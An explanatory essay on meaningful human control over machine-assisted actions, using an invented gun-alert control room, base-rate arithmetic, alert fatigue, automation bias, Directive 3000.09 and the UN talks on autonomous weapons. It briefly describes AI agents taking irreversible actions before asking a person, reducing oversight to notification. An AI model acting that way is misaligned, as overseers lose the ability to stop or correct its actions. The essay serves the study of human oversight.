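# Meaningful human control over AI-assisted actions: how to tell whether a person really acknowledged and acted on a machine alert

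## From machine detection to human action: the stages of an alert

Human control over a machine-assisted action is meaningful when it is substantial enough to count, morally or legally, as more than the mere presence of a person. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and people now apply the idea to hospitals, police work, lending and software that acts by itself. In much of this work, a machine detects something, estimates what it is, and sends a person an alert, a message that something may need a decision. The person responds, and an action may follow. Afterwards, an investigator or a court may have little evidence other than the record. If that record contains the word "approved" with a name and a time, what does it show about the person's part in the decision?

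A recorded acknowledgement shows at least that somebody used that account to press a button. To tell whether the person read the alert, had any means of checking it, or could still have stopped what came next, one has to know how the acknowledgement got into the record.

### Sixteen seconds in a control room

Take an invented example. A college has two hundred cameras, software that searches the pictures for guns, and a control room with one operator on duty. On a Tuesday afternoon a man crosses the car park with something long and dark under his arm. The system writes this:

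| Time | Stage | Who or what does the work | Line in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:12:04 | Detection | Software on camera 31 | Possible weapon; frame number; position; score 0.71 |
| 15:12:05 | Correlation | Software on a server | Five frames and a second camera joined as event 4417 |
| 15:12:06 | Classification | A larger model on the server | "Long gun"; score 0.88; model version |
| 15:12:07 | Presentation | Alert software | Alert to operator's screen, one still image |
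| 15:12:12 | Acknowledgement | Operator | "Acknowledged"; user name |
| 15:12:19 | Decision | Operator | "Validated"; user name |
| 15:12:20 | Action | Alert software, then police | Message to police dispatcher |

At the detection stage, software on the camera looks for a signal by comparing shapes in each frame with shapes it has learned. The comparison is rough because the software runs on a small, cheap processor. *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* (2021) describes a system that does light detection and classification on a low-cost camera and heavier classification on a cloud server. Each detection leaves a trace consisting of a frame, a position and a score. If the software misses a gun, it leaves no trace, so the record of alerts omits the system's worst failures.

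Correlation links that signal with others. A single video frame is poor evidence because a shadow or a folded umbrella can briefly look like a gun barrel. In *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017), the test alarm went off only after five successive frames had shown a pistol. *MULTICAST* (2021), another handgun alarm, keeps a confirmation level for each possible weapon, resets it to zero if later frames do not confirm the detection, and requests human verification when the level marks a critical situation. In security centres where analysts watch computer networks for intruders, correlation means joining many separate alerts into an account of one attack, as Ndichu, Ban and colleagues describe in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). In both settings, the person who receives the alert sees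 a single event, which includes any mistakes made in the grouping.

The next stage is classification, in which the software labels the detected object. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) gives examples of errors at this stage. A classifier that examined only the object labelled a student's book as a gun, and the error disappeared once the software also considered the student's posture. In another picture, it missed a real gun held by a person at the back because the image was poor. Hands wrapped around a weapon can also hide it. The record keeps the label and the score, and perhaps the model version.

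No person has acted before the presentation stage, when the alert software shows the operator some of what the machine has gathered. The designers have already decided whether the operator sees a still or a clip, the label alone or with its score, and one camera or several. The college's log records that a still image went to the screen but does not keep the image. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes a fuller design that treats a human decision as evidence in its own right, and so records the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications.

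The operator first acknowledges the alert. In a control room, the acknowledge button may do no more than silence a buzzer or show colleagues that someone has taken the alert. The operator makes the decision separately, in this case seven seconds later, by choosing "validate" or "cancel". The time between an alert's appearance and its dismissal is its dwell time, here twelve seconds. Some systems use one button for both acknowledgement and decision, so a single log entry records both.

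Real systems are organized in much the same way. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes Omnilert, a weapons detection system that draws on more than 7,000 school cameras. When the software flags a possible firearm, trained safety staff immediately review the alert and either cancel it, which ends the matter, or validate it and notify the county police. Other administrators receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only for awareness. Two people can therefore receive the same alert when only one of them has a decision to make, and a log entry showing that the other opened it is evidence only of receipt.

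An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation or warning. At the college, "cancel" would have been an override. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning accountability in systems built on language models, defines override authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. It also separates substantive review, in which a person questions the evidence and the reasoning, from ceremonial review, in which someone with the right to approve signs off without any real judgement of the case.

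The action comes last, and often someone else performs it. The college's log ends with a message to a dispatcher. If there is a record of what the dispatcher told the officers and what the officers did, the police will have it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides a similar chain into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and assigns responsibility for each. The model's owner is responsible for the accuracy of a prediction, with a model card (a published summary of how the model performs) as evidence. Whoever set the system's objective is responsible for the grounds of a recommendation. A decision needs a record of how the person came to adopt the recommendation, whether by "judgement or a reflex". For execution, the organisation that deployed the system has to show that it had the authority to act and whether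 anyone could undo the result. This allocation is Darapaneni and colleagues' own synthesis, and no court has adopted it as a whole. It does show that "validated" is evidence about only one link in the chain, and that a fault in the label or in the dispatcher's message needs other evidence.

### In the loop and on the loop

At the college, nothing goes to the police until the operator validates the alert. The operator is a human in the loop, a person who must approve each action. If the system instead messaged the police after twenty seconds unless somebody cancelled, the operator would be on the loop, watching and able to intervene. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe the person in the loop as a gate, without whom the process produces nothing, and the person on the loop as a switch, who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. An older scale of automation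 puts a computer that acts if the human approves and one that allows a short time for a veto at neighbouring levels, but Baum and Laux argue that the two differ in kind.

The difference matters most when the operator does nothing. If she has left the room, no police come with a gate, but they still come with a switch, so an empty line in the log can mean either outcome depending on the design. *AOS* asks designers to decide beforehand what happens when the human is unavailable, whether that is a timeout, another approver, a safe fallback or termination. If a timeout counts as consent, the system acts without her approval, so it has a switch even if it is sold as having a gate.

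Neither position guarantees that the person is paying attention. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", because the term describes where the person stands in the chain of causes. They argue that legal oversight also requires real preparedness and the capacity to intervene effectively. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a related complaint about AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps with little direction. They attribute some of the confusion to the phrase "human in the loop", which comes from three fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential acts; and in machine learning, the person supplies feedback for training. A company that advertises a human in the loop could mean any of these.

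Darapaneni and colleagues add a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate. They say this person sees harm to individuals late, people on the loop become less vigilant over time, and people in the loop start to rubber-stamp when the volume rises.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose that over some period the college's software examines 100,000 objects that people carry past the cameras, and that ten of them are guns (a grim figure, but it keeps the sums easy). The software catches nine of the ten. It also raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the harmless objects, one in a thousand, which sounds very good. But there are 99,990 harmless objects, and one in a thousand of those is about 100. The operator receives about 109 alerts, of which nine are real:

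P(gun given an alert) = 9 ÷ (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

So about eleven alerts in twelve are false, even though nothing is wrong with the detector. Guns are rare, so a small error rate on a huge number of harmless objects produces far more alerts than a high success rate on ten guns. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. For the same reason, the 0.88 beside "long gun" in the log does not mean that the man in the car park has an 88% chance of carrying one.

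If the software caught all ten guns, the share of real alerts would rise only to about 9%. If the false alarm rate fell tenfold, to 0.01%, there would still be ten false alerts beside the nine real ones, so slightly more than half of all alerts would be false. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made a similar calculation for a small computer network with about 100,000 events a day and at most two real intrusions. With a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, staff would get 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of all alarms would be genuine. At that point, he wrote, "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". For two thirds of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, even with a detector that missed nothing.

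Axelsson assumed his rates and stated his remark about the staff as a belief. Later measurement found a smaller share of true alerts than in his example. Ndichu and colleagues cite a large working security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, were linked to a true attack, compared with one in twelve for the college operator.

Analysts pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that were irrelevant or excessive, a decline called alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues attribute it to detection rules that are designed to miss very little and so produce more alerts than analysts have time to review. They propose measuring it by the share of alerts left undecided, the false positive rate, and the drop in an analyst's accuracy over a shift, and comparing each with a tolerance that the site sets. Analysts under this pressure suppress whole categories of alerts,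 skim by severity, or rely on the tool's severity score.

That last habit can become automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Darapaneni and colleagues cite 1999 work by Skitka and others, in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. Under the European Union's AI Act, which names this bias, people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to remain aware of it. Relying on the absence of an alert is harder to guard against because it is almost always right. In the college example, the software raises no alert for some 99,891 objects, only one of which is a gun, so an operator who checks only when alerted will miss it.

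Fatigue and automation bias can lead to opposite errors. A tired operator may cancel a real alert because the last eleven were false alarms triggered by umbrellas, while a trusting operator may validate a false alert because the screen says "long gun". Both appear in the log as a quick click by an authorised user. Accuracy does not readily reveal either problem, because an operator who cancelled all 109 alerts without looking would be right about 92% of the time.

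### Presence, judgement and effect

"Validated, 15:12:19" might therefore support any of three claims. The first, presence, is that a person was there and responded. The second, judgement, is that the person considered this case, on some evidence, and could have decided the other way. The third, effect, is that the decision changed what happened, or that a different decision would have changed it.

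An operator can easily be present without judging an alert, or judge it well without affecting the outcome. If she clicks "validate" while talking on the phone, she has judged nothing, but her click still sends armed officers to a car park. A colleague might check a second camera, recognise a surveyor's tripod and cancel, but his correct judgment has no effect if the system had already messaged the police at 15:12:07. When an AI agent commits an irreversible act before asking, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

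*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets out four conditions for a human checkpoint that help separate these claims. The first, causal power, means that the person can stop or change the action, and it corresponds to effect. The other three concern judgement. Epistemic access means that the person has the evidence needed to understand the decision before it takes effect. The person also needs self-control, which an impossible queue or a forced default can take away, and fitting intentions, meaning that they actually intend to oversee. The author applied these tests to their own approval queue, which was built to preserve human-only decisions, and it failed. According to the book, research on human checkpoints is thin and no one has validated a universal test.

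Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. To intervene, they argue, a person needs enough understanding to see that action is due and enough causal influence to carry it out. They warn that an organisation that gives people the responsibility without the means creates an illusion of human control.

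The operator's effect on an outcome is hard to determine even from an accurate record. If she agrees with the machine, the outcome is the one it recommended, and nothing visible has changed. At a gate, her agreement was still necessary. With a switch, as Baum and Laux point out, watching the process and deliberately leaving it alone makes no causal difference to that particular output, although she would have stopped a bad one. The important fact in both cases is what would have happened if she had decided otherwise, which a log of actual events may not show.

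*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes the criterion that a record can answer a factual question only if its contents settle the answer. Whether a human could have intervened depends on whether someone had the authority and a usable interval to act, and a bare log of actions, times and permissions contains neither. Making the log tamper-proof does not help, since that proves only that nobody altered it. Adding the missing facts would make the question answerable in principle, though Janssen concedes that a record of the right form can still be incomplete or false. He has published a plan for testing the criterion on expert panels but no results.

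People disagree about how much this control requires. Some hold that authorisation by a responsible person is enough, while others hold that a person must understand and judge each case. A third view places control in the whole system of design, rules, training and supervision around the person, and a fourth is that human review often gives false assurance. The disagreements are about what an acknowledgement proves, what a high rate of agreement with the machine proves, whether people can check the machine's output, and whether their decision determines the outcome.

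## The view that authorisation by a responsible person is enough

A contract usually binds a person who signed it without reading it. A court does not need to know what she was thinking, because signing has a legal effect and she had the right to sign. On the view that authorisation is enough, a commander's approval of a machine-assisted action works the same way. Her office gives her authority to approve certain actions within certain rules, and once she approves one, she is responsible for it and cannot escape blame by saying that she hardly looked.

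Her click is also only the last human contribution. By the time an alert reaches her, engineers have decided what the system may treat as a target, testers have measured how often it is wrong, lawyers have reviewed it, and senior officers have written rules of engagement, which set out when their forces may fire. If all these people did their jobs well, she may have little left to decide, and a fast approval is no cause for suspicion. This kind of control is also easier to check than a commander's thoughts, which nobody can inspect, because anybody with access to the files can find out whether she had the authority and the training.

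### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US military has written much of this approach into policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, took effect that January and replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. Its central requirement is that designers build weapon systems so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

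The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets an operator has selected, although the machine may find, track, identify and prioritise them and time the shot. An operator can select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but naming a model of tank and leaving the machine to find examples does not count as selecting them.

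Most of the duties arise long before anyone uses the weapon. Testers must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions she performs and which the machine performs. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement, and lawyers must review the weapon. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The people who authorise or operate it must do so with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement.

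Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior approvals. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles from sudden attack by hitting equipment rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

The glossary defines "operator" (a person who operates a platform or weapon system) but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed an opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text, and the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, pointed out that the new version still did not explain the phrase.

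A second gap matters more for interpreting an approval in a log. The directive requires a design that allows judgement, but the operator may never exercise it. Suppose that software proposes targets and an operator approves each one. The system counts as semi-autonomous, and so is exempt from senior review, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. But the directive contains no test for whether she has kept it. If she approves every proposal unread, someone who thinks authorisation is enough can say that she is still selecting the targets, because nothing is engaged without her consent. In practice, though, the software has selected them, and the system remains exempt from senior review because she routinely consents.

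Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande describe another aspect of the same weakness in *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They argue that people still read the definition as if it were about drones and munitions, even though the software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets can itself select and engage them. They want the definition to cover that software explicitly.

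### Why the United States prefers "appropriate" to "meaningful"

American officials have resisted the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, quotes their reasons in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). The United States told the UN Secretary-General that a focus on control would "obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties. It argued that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context, and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

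The exempt defensive weapons show what the Americans mean by "appropriate" judgement. When many missiles are approaching a ship at once, a sailor who had to approve each interception might approve the last few too late. Very little judgement during the attack could therefore be appropriate, provided that people had thought hard beforehand about when to switch the system on. Unlike "meaningful", "appropriate" doesn't suggest a minimum that applies everywhere. The drawback is that the department that wants to use the weapon also decides how much judgement is appropriate.

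Heather Roff thinks the two phrases mean essentially the same thing. She helped develop the concept of meaningful human control with Richard Moyes of Article 36, the British disarmament group that coined the term. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she argues that the concept was always about processes and rules and never required physical control of a weapon. Under the US military's manual, the legal duties to spare civilians and avoid excessive harm apply to people, since a weapon cannot have obligations. American doctrine also divides control into positive control, the assurance that forces carry out authoritative instructions, and negative control, the prevention of unauthorised use. Roff thinks both concern who may authorise what, and who may delegate that authority to whom.

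Roff adds that nobody has ever had physical control of a weapon after releasing it, whether it came from a sling or a missile silo. Preferring an unguided mortar to a more accurate autonomous system because a human fired the mortar could mean killing more people. Zamani illustrates the problem with Russia's Uran-9 combat robot, which depended in Syria on remote control that frequently failed. These are good arguments against equating control with physically operating a weapon, but they do not settle how much a commander may delegate, which Roff calls "the rub".

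### The directive in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 text was still in force in June 2026, when President Trump ordered a revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. It is not clear whether the department met the deadline. The memorandum bases public trust in the military on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" and does not mention human judgement. It does require AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action.

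A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense, worried that a rushed update might shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. People also disagreed about the directive's basic terms. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions rather than starting again.

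The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill, finished by the Senate Armed Services Committee on 10 June, that would turn the phrase into a legal duty. The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a stronger demand than designing weapons that allow it. It also specifies some of what this involves: supervision by operators, a way to intervene or stop the system, a fallback to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft is not law, but it shows that legislators who largely supported autonomous weapons still thought the existing phrase needed more detail.

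The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office to show that weapons behave as expected. That year's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two thirds. If control is supposed to come from design and testing rather than from the operator, a cut that large reduces human control, even if commanders keep the same authority and operators still have to click.

The department also adopted a policy that its suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In early 2026 it took steps against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association describes those steps as coercive. In the department's view, the law and the chain of command determine what a model may do, and the supplier has no separate say.

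### Control exercised in advance

If approval can come before the details of a case are known, it may not need to come at the moment of action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a guest post making this argument on its law blog after a 2018 round table, though not as its own position. People write an autonomous weapon's software and define the decision processes it follows, so the choice is between a human decision made live and one made earlier that a machine carries out. On this account, people exercise control through the control system, and whether anyone needs to be in or on the loop depends on whether the operation would otherwise stay within the commander's intent and the law.

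A stronger form of the argument is that the machine acts as an extension of its user's will. If it reliably pursues the goals she has set, and stops when those goals would lead her to stop, then its actions express what she wants, even if she is asleep at the time. Requiring her to approve each step would then only add delay.

One reader of the ICRC post objected that programmers cannot foresee what a machine that learns will go on to learn. The author replied that developers would have to limit in advance what it could learn and verify that it stayed within those limits, but conceded that it was an open question whether a weapon would need a new legal review each time it learned something significant. Even software that never changes raises a different problem. A commander may want the enemy's tanks destroyed but have formed no intention about a tank parked beside a clinic, because nobody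 has told her about it, so the machine has no intention of hers about that tank to carry out. The author partly allows for this by accepting that the law may require considerable direct human involvement in some attacks.

The accountable person can also be harder to identify when the last human decision is far removed from the event. Zamani observes that finding this person is relatively easy for a munition that picks its own target, because a human launched it. Software that plans operations in place of human staff can leave a long gap between the last human decision and the strike.

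At least one government has taken up a cautious version of this position. In September 2026, near the end of three years of UN talks on autonomous weapons, Türkiye put its interpretation of the draft conclusions on record. According to an automatic UN transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement created no legal standards beyond existing international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, and did not require "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. Türkiye also held that the text allowed for autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. This interpretation is fairly modest, because a government could accept all of it and still insist that a person approve each strike.

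### What would count as evidence, and the main objection

In the invented college control room, the operator validated a gun alert seven seconds after acknowledging it. An investigator who thought authorisation was enough would ask whether the college had authorised her to validate alerts, whether she had completed her training, whether written rules covered the situation, and whether the user name in the log was hers. If all the answers were yes, the investigator would conclude that she was in control and the decision was hers. For a weapon, the investigator's file would hold training certificates, test reports, the legal review, any senior approvals, the rules of engagement and the name of the officer who authorised the attack.

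Nearly all of this evidence is created before the alert appears, and it would look the same whether the approver studied the picture or pressed the button without looking at it. The paperwork can therefore be in order even when nobody has judged the case.

Defenders of the view can reply that an officer who approves without looking has broken a rule, because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate care, and that her superiors can punish her. She resembles a driver who shuts her eyes but remains responsible for the car. But people blame that driver because she has let the car go out of control, so someone can be fully responsible for a thing she is not controlling. The officer's superiors can punish her only if they find out that she did not look. Training certificates and a user name will not show this, so they would need evidence of how she handled the alert, which this view was supposed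 to make unnecessary.

The better reply is that people exercised the judgement earlier, when they designed, tested and approved the system. This may well be correct for a ship's missile defences. It works less well for the college, where about eleven alerts in twelve were false and the designers relied on the operator to reject them. Her judgement was part of the system the college approved. If she validates whatever appears on the screen, the college is running a different system from the one it authorised, so even an investigator who cares only about authorisation has to find out whether she looked before validating.

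## The view that a person must understand and judge each case

On a second view of human control, a person controls an attack only if she understands what she is approving and judges it herself. An officer who approves an attack without looking at it does not meet this requirement, even if she has the authority to approve it.

In 2013, the disarmament group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and published a critical report on the UK government's policy on "killer robots". The group's full demand was for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, explained the reasoning in a background paper for a UN meeting of experts in Geneva in April 2016.

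Article 36 starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates that they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising substantive control. The organisation therefore concludes that human control is necessary and must reach a threshold, which it calls "meaningful".

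The first premise rules out little, since somebody switches on even the most autonomous weapon. The second is much more demanding and counts against the college operator who validates a gun alert while talking on the phone, even though she is at her desk, trained and authorised.

### The four elements

Article 36 names four elements that together give a person control, but it does not define cognitive clarity. The first element is predictable, reliable and transparent technology. Users should know what responses to expect from it and understand how it works, and if it fails, it should not cause the outcomes they wanted to avoid. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), add that an operator should be able to question a system about the goals and reasoning behind its actions. They want interfaces that suit the people who will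 use them rather than "an ideal user in a lab".

The second element is accurate information. A commander needs to know what she is trying to destroy, what harm she wants to avoid, and who and what else is in the area. She also needs to know which objects the weapon will treat as targets, and whether it will hit them with a large blast or a narrow projectile. Without that information she cannot control the attack, however well the weapon works.

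Third, the judgement has to be timely. She must activate the weapon while her information is still accurate, and if the weapon will run for a long time, there may need to be a way to stop it. Roff and Moyes allow "another system, process, or human" to intervene, and say that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. A person cannot judge anything in a picosecond, and if a machine intervenes instead, the only human judgement may be the one at the start.

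The last element is accountability, which covers the commander and the people who built the weapon and supplied the information. Roff and Moyes point out that accountability also works in advance, because people who expect to face consequences have a reason to take care.

Test reports and training certificates are relevant to several of these elements, as they are to the view that authorisation is enough. But Article 36 also wants all the information to reach a person who can make an informed judgement about a particular attack before activating the weapon.

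### The legal argument about attacks

Article 36 argues that international humanitarian law already requires this judgement, because the law places duties on people. A weapon that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is running a process, not applying the rule that attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones. The commander takes that process into account when she decides whether an attack would be lawful.

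Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, choose suitable means, and cancel or suspend the attack in certain circumstances. They must also direct it at a specific military objective, and an object counts as one only if attacking it offers a military advantage at the time. The organisation Article 36 concludes from these rules that a machine cannot move from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement, or set its own military objective without human authorisation.

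This conclusion does not depend on the machine's accuracy, so even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would need a person to judge each attack. Article 36 regards programming a decision in advance as giving up the decision, because the law requires judgement case by case, while people who think that control can come in advance regard it as a human decision made early.

Much then depends on how large an attack can be. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects. A commander might approve a twenty-minute attack on five tanks in a valley she has watched all morning, or an attack on every enemy tank in a district over the next twelve hours. Each is arguably one attack with one human judgement, so both could meet the requirement. But in the second case, she knows very little about where the tanks will be, or what will be next to them, when the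 weapon detects them.

Area and duration multiply each other's effects. If a civilian vehicle turns up in each square kilometre about once an hour, an attack lasting twenty minutes over three square kilometres will meet about one unexpected vehicle (3 × ⅓). An attack lasting twelve hours over a hundred square kilometres will meet about 1,200 (100 × 12). These figures are invented, but Article 36 makes the general point that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer time makes an attack less predictable and so reduces control. A large area of sea may still be easier to understand than a smaller area of land.

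Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will lead armed forces to define attacks more and more broadly. At the extreme, a commander might approve a whole operation based on its expected overall results, even if individual strikes within it broke the law. Legal reviews of new weapons would be a poor safeguard, because the weapons would weaken the tests that reviewers apply. Article 36 concedes that the law does not settle where one attack ends and another begins. States would therefore need to agree on a limit to what counts as one attack, or armed forces could comply with Article 36's proposal simply by defining an attack more broadly.

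In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that a person cannot fully verify a target before launch if the weapon picks it. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one they classified. A person who picks the target can do all of this before launch, but when the weapon picks it, there is no particular target yet to confirm.

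The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars, shows how targeting is divided between people and a machine. People decide beforehand that active hostile radars are military objectives, and they load a library of radar signals. The Harpy then selects which radar to hit.

Sari directs this argument at the ICRC, which holds that only humans may decide whether an attack is lawful. For a weapon that chooses its own targets, the ICRC says users must be satisfied when they activate it that every strike it might make would be lawful. Sari replies that nobody can complete that assessment at activation, so the ICRC's position implies that all such weapons are unlawful, which the ICRC does not accept. He would let machines do some of the verifying if the operator could predict how they would do it and account for it afterwards.

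This objection is strong against anyone who wants both human judgement about each target and weapons that find their own targets, but weaker against someone who would give up those weapons. Sari considers returning control to an operator before each strike, but he calls this "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the attack. Someone who thinks a person must judge each case could accept that military disadvantage.

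### How much control for which weapon

Requiring a person to judge each case would have very serious drawbacks for some weapons, since a crew under rocket fire may have no time to assess each rocket. *Filling the Empty Box* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) addresses this by varying the control it requires.

They give the human three roles. As a fail-safe, the person stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing excessive damage. The person also makes it possible to hold somebody responsible if the use of the weapon breaks the law. As a moral agent, the person ensures that a human makes decisions about the lives, bodies and property of others, including enemy soldiers. An operator who understood nothing could perhaps still take the blame, but she would be useless as a fail-safe because she could not tell when the machine was wrong.

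Amoroso and Tamburrini then adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the person and the software do | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses one | Default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Attacks on targets that people chose at the planning stage; some attacks on people where no civilians are present |
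| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can abort | Purely defensive systems, such as Israel's Iron Dome against rockets |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation | No exception proposed |

States would agree on the exceptions as if-then rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the surroundings and how the weapon works, and the "then" part sets the level. For example, a weapon that loiters in search of targets, learns its own decision rules or operates in a swarm is harder to predict, so the rules should tend to set level 1 or 2.

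The scheme avoids two mistakes that Amoroso and Tamburrini find in other proposals. The first is to place human control at the planning stage, as a Dutch approach does. This may suit targets known in advance, but it is too permissive for those that turn up during a mission. The second is to apply a single strict rule to every weapon, which would treat a defence against rockets like a weapon that searches for targets in a town.

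The college's software waits for an approval, which is only level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat level 3 as an exception that needs a reason. They think it is enough in a planned attack because the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed on the battlefield that would make the attack unlawful.

However, the levels describe what operators are supposed to do. An operator who always takes the first target on the list is nominally at level 2, but has no more influence than someone at level 3 who approves everything. Amoroso and Tamburrini ask for training against automation bias, and for weapons that can explain their proposals in terms a person can follow, which they admitted in 2019 was difficult with the more advanced learning systems.

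### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of autonomous weapons. The United States and some other military powers opposed a binding instrument. The talks took place in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group works by consensus. Its later drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

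The requirement became weaker during drafting. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a November 2024 version that prohibited the use of weapons that operate without such judgement and control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts that the following year the chair asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can exercise control beforehand. By December 2025 the prohibition was gone, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) stated that judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. Using a weapon without human control would have been unlawful in itself under the earlier wording, but under the later wording control is a means of complying with other rules.

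The December draft listed concrete measures. States should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, even by learning during use. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to disable itself. The draft also confined the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The limits on time, area and number of engagements address Article 36's worry about large attacks, although the draft contains no figures.

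The December draft called on states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" but did not specify any measures for doing so. Elsewhere it called for understandable interfaces and for training in what the weapons can and cannot do.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described a requirement of "control and human judgment" and measures specifying how people exercise them. One measure still concerned mission parameters, according to a United Nations transcript of the final day. Human Rights Watch (2026) had recommended applying the word "human" to both nouns, because the phrase could allow a machine to supply the control.

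Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations were also dropped from the final version of the text in the last days. It says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Three of the deleted terms correspond closely to Article 36's first element, which is predictable, reliable and transparent technology. Human Rights Watch's account of the deletions does not mention bias.

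One of the chair's changes weakened a requirement central to this view. The December draft had asked states to ensure that people understood the weapons' capabilities, limitations and likely effects. The new wording required only that such understanding be possible. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026) transcript, the chair explained on 3 September that understanding "is difficult to ensure". A weapon with a clear manual could meet the new standard even if its operator had never read the manual.

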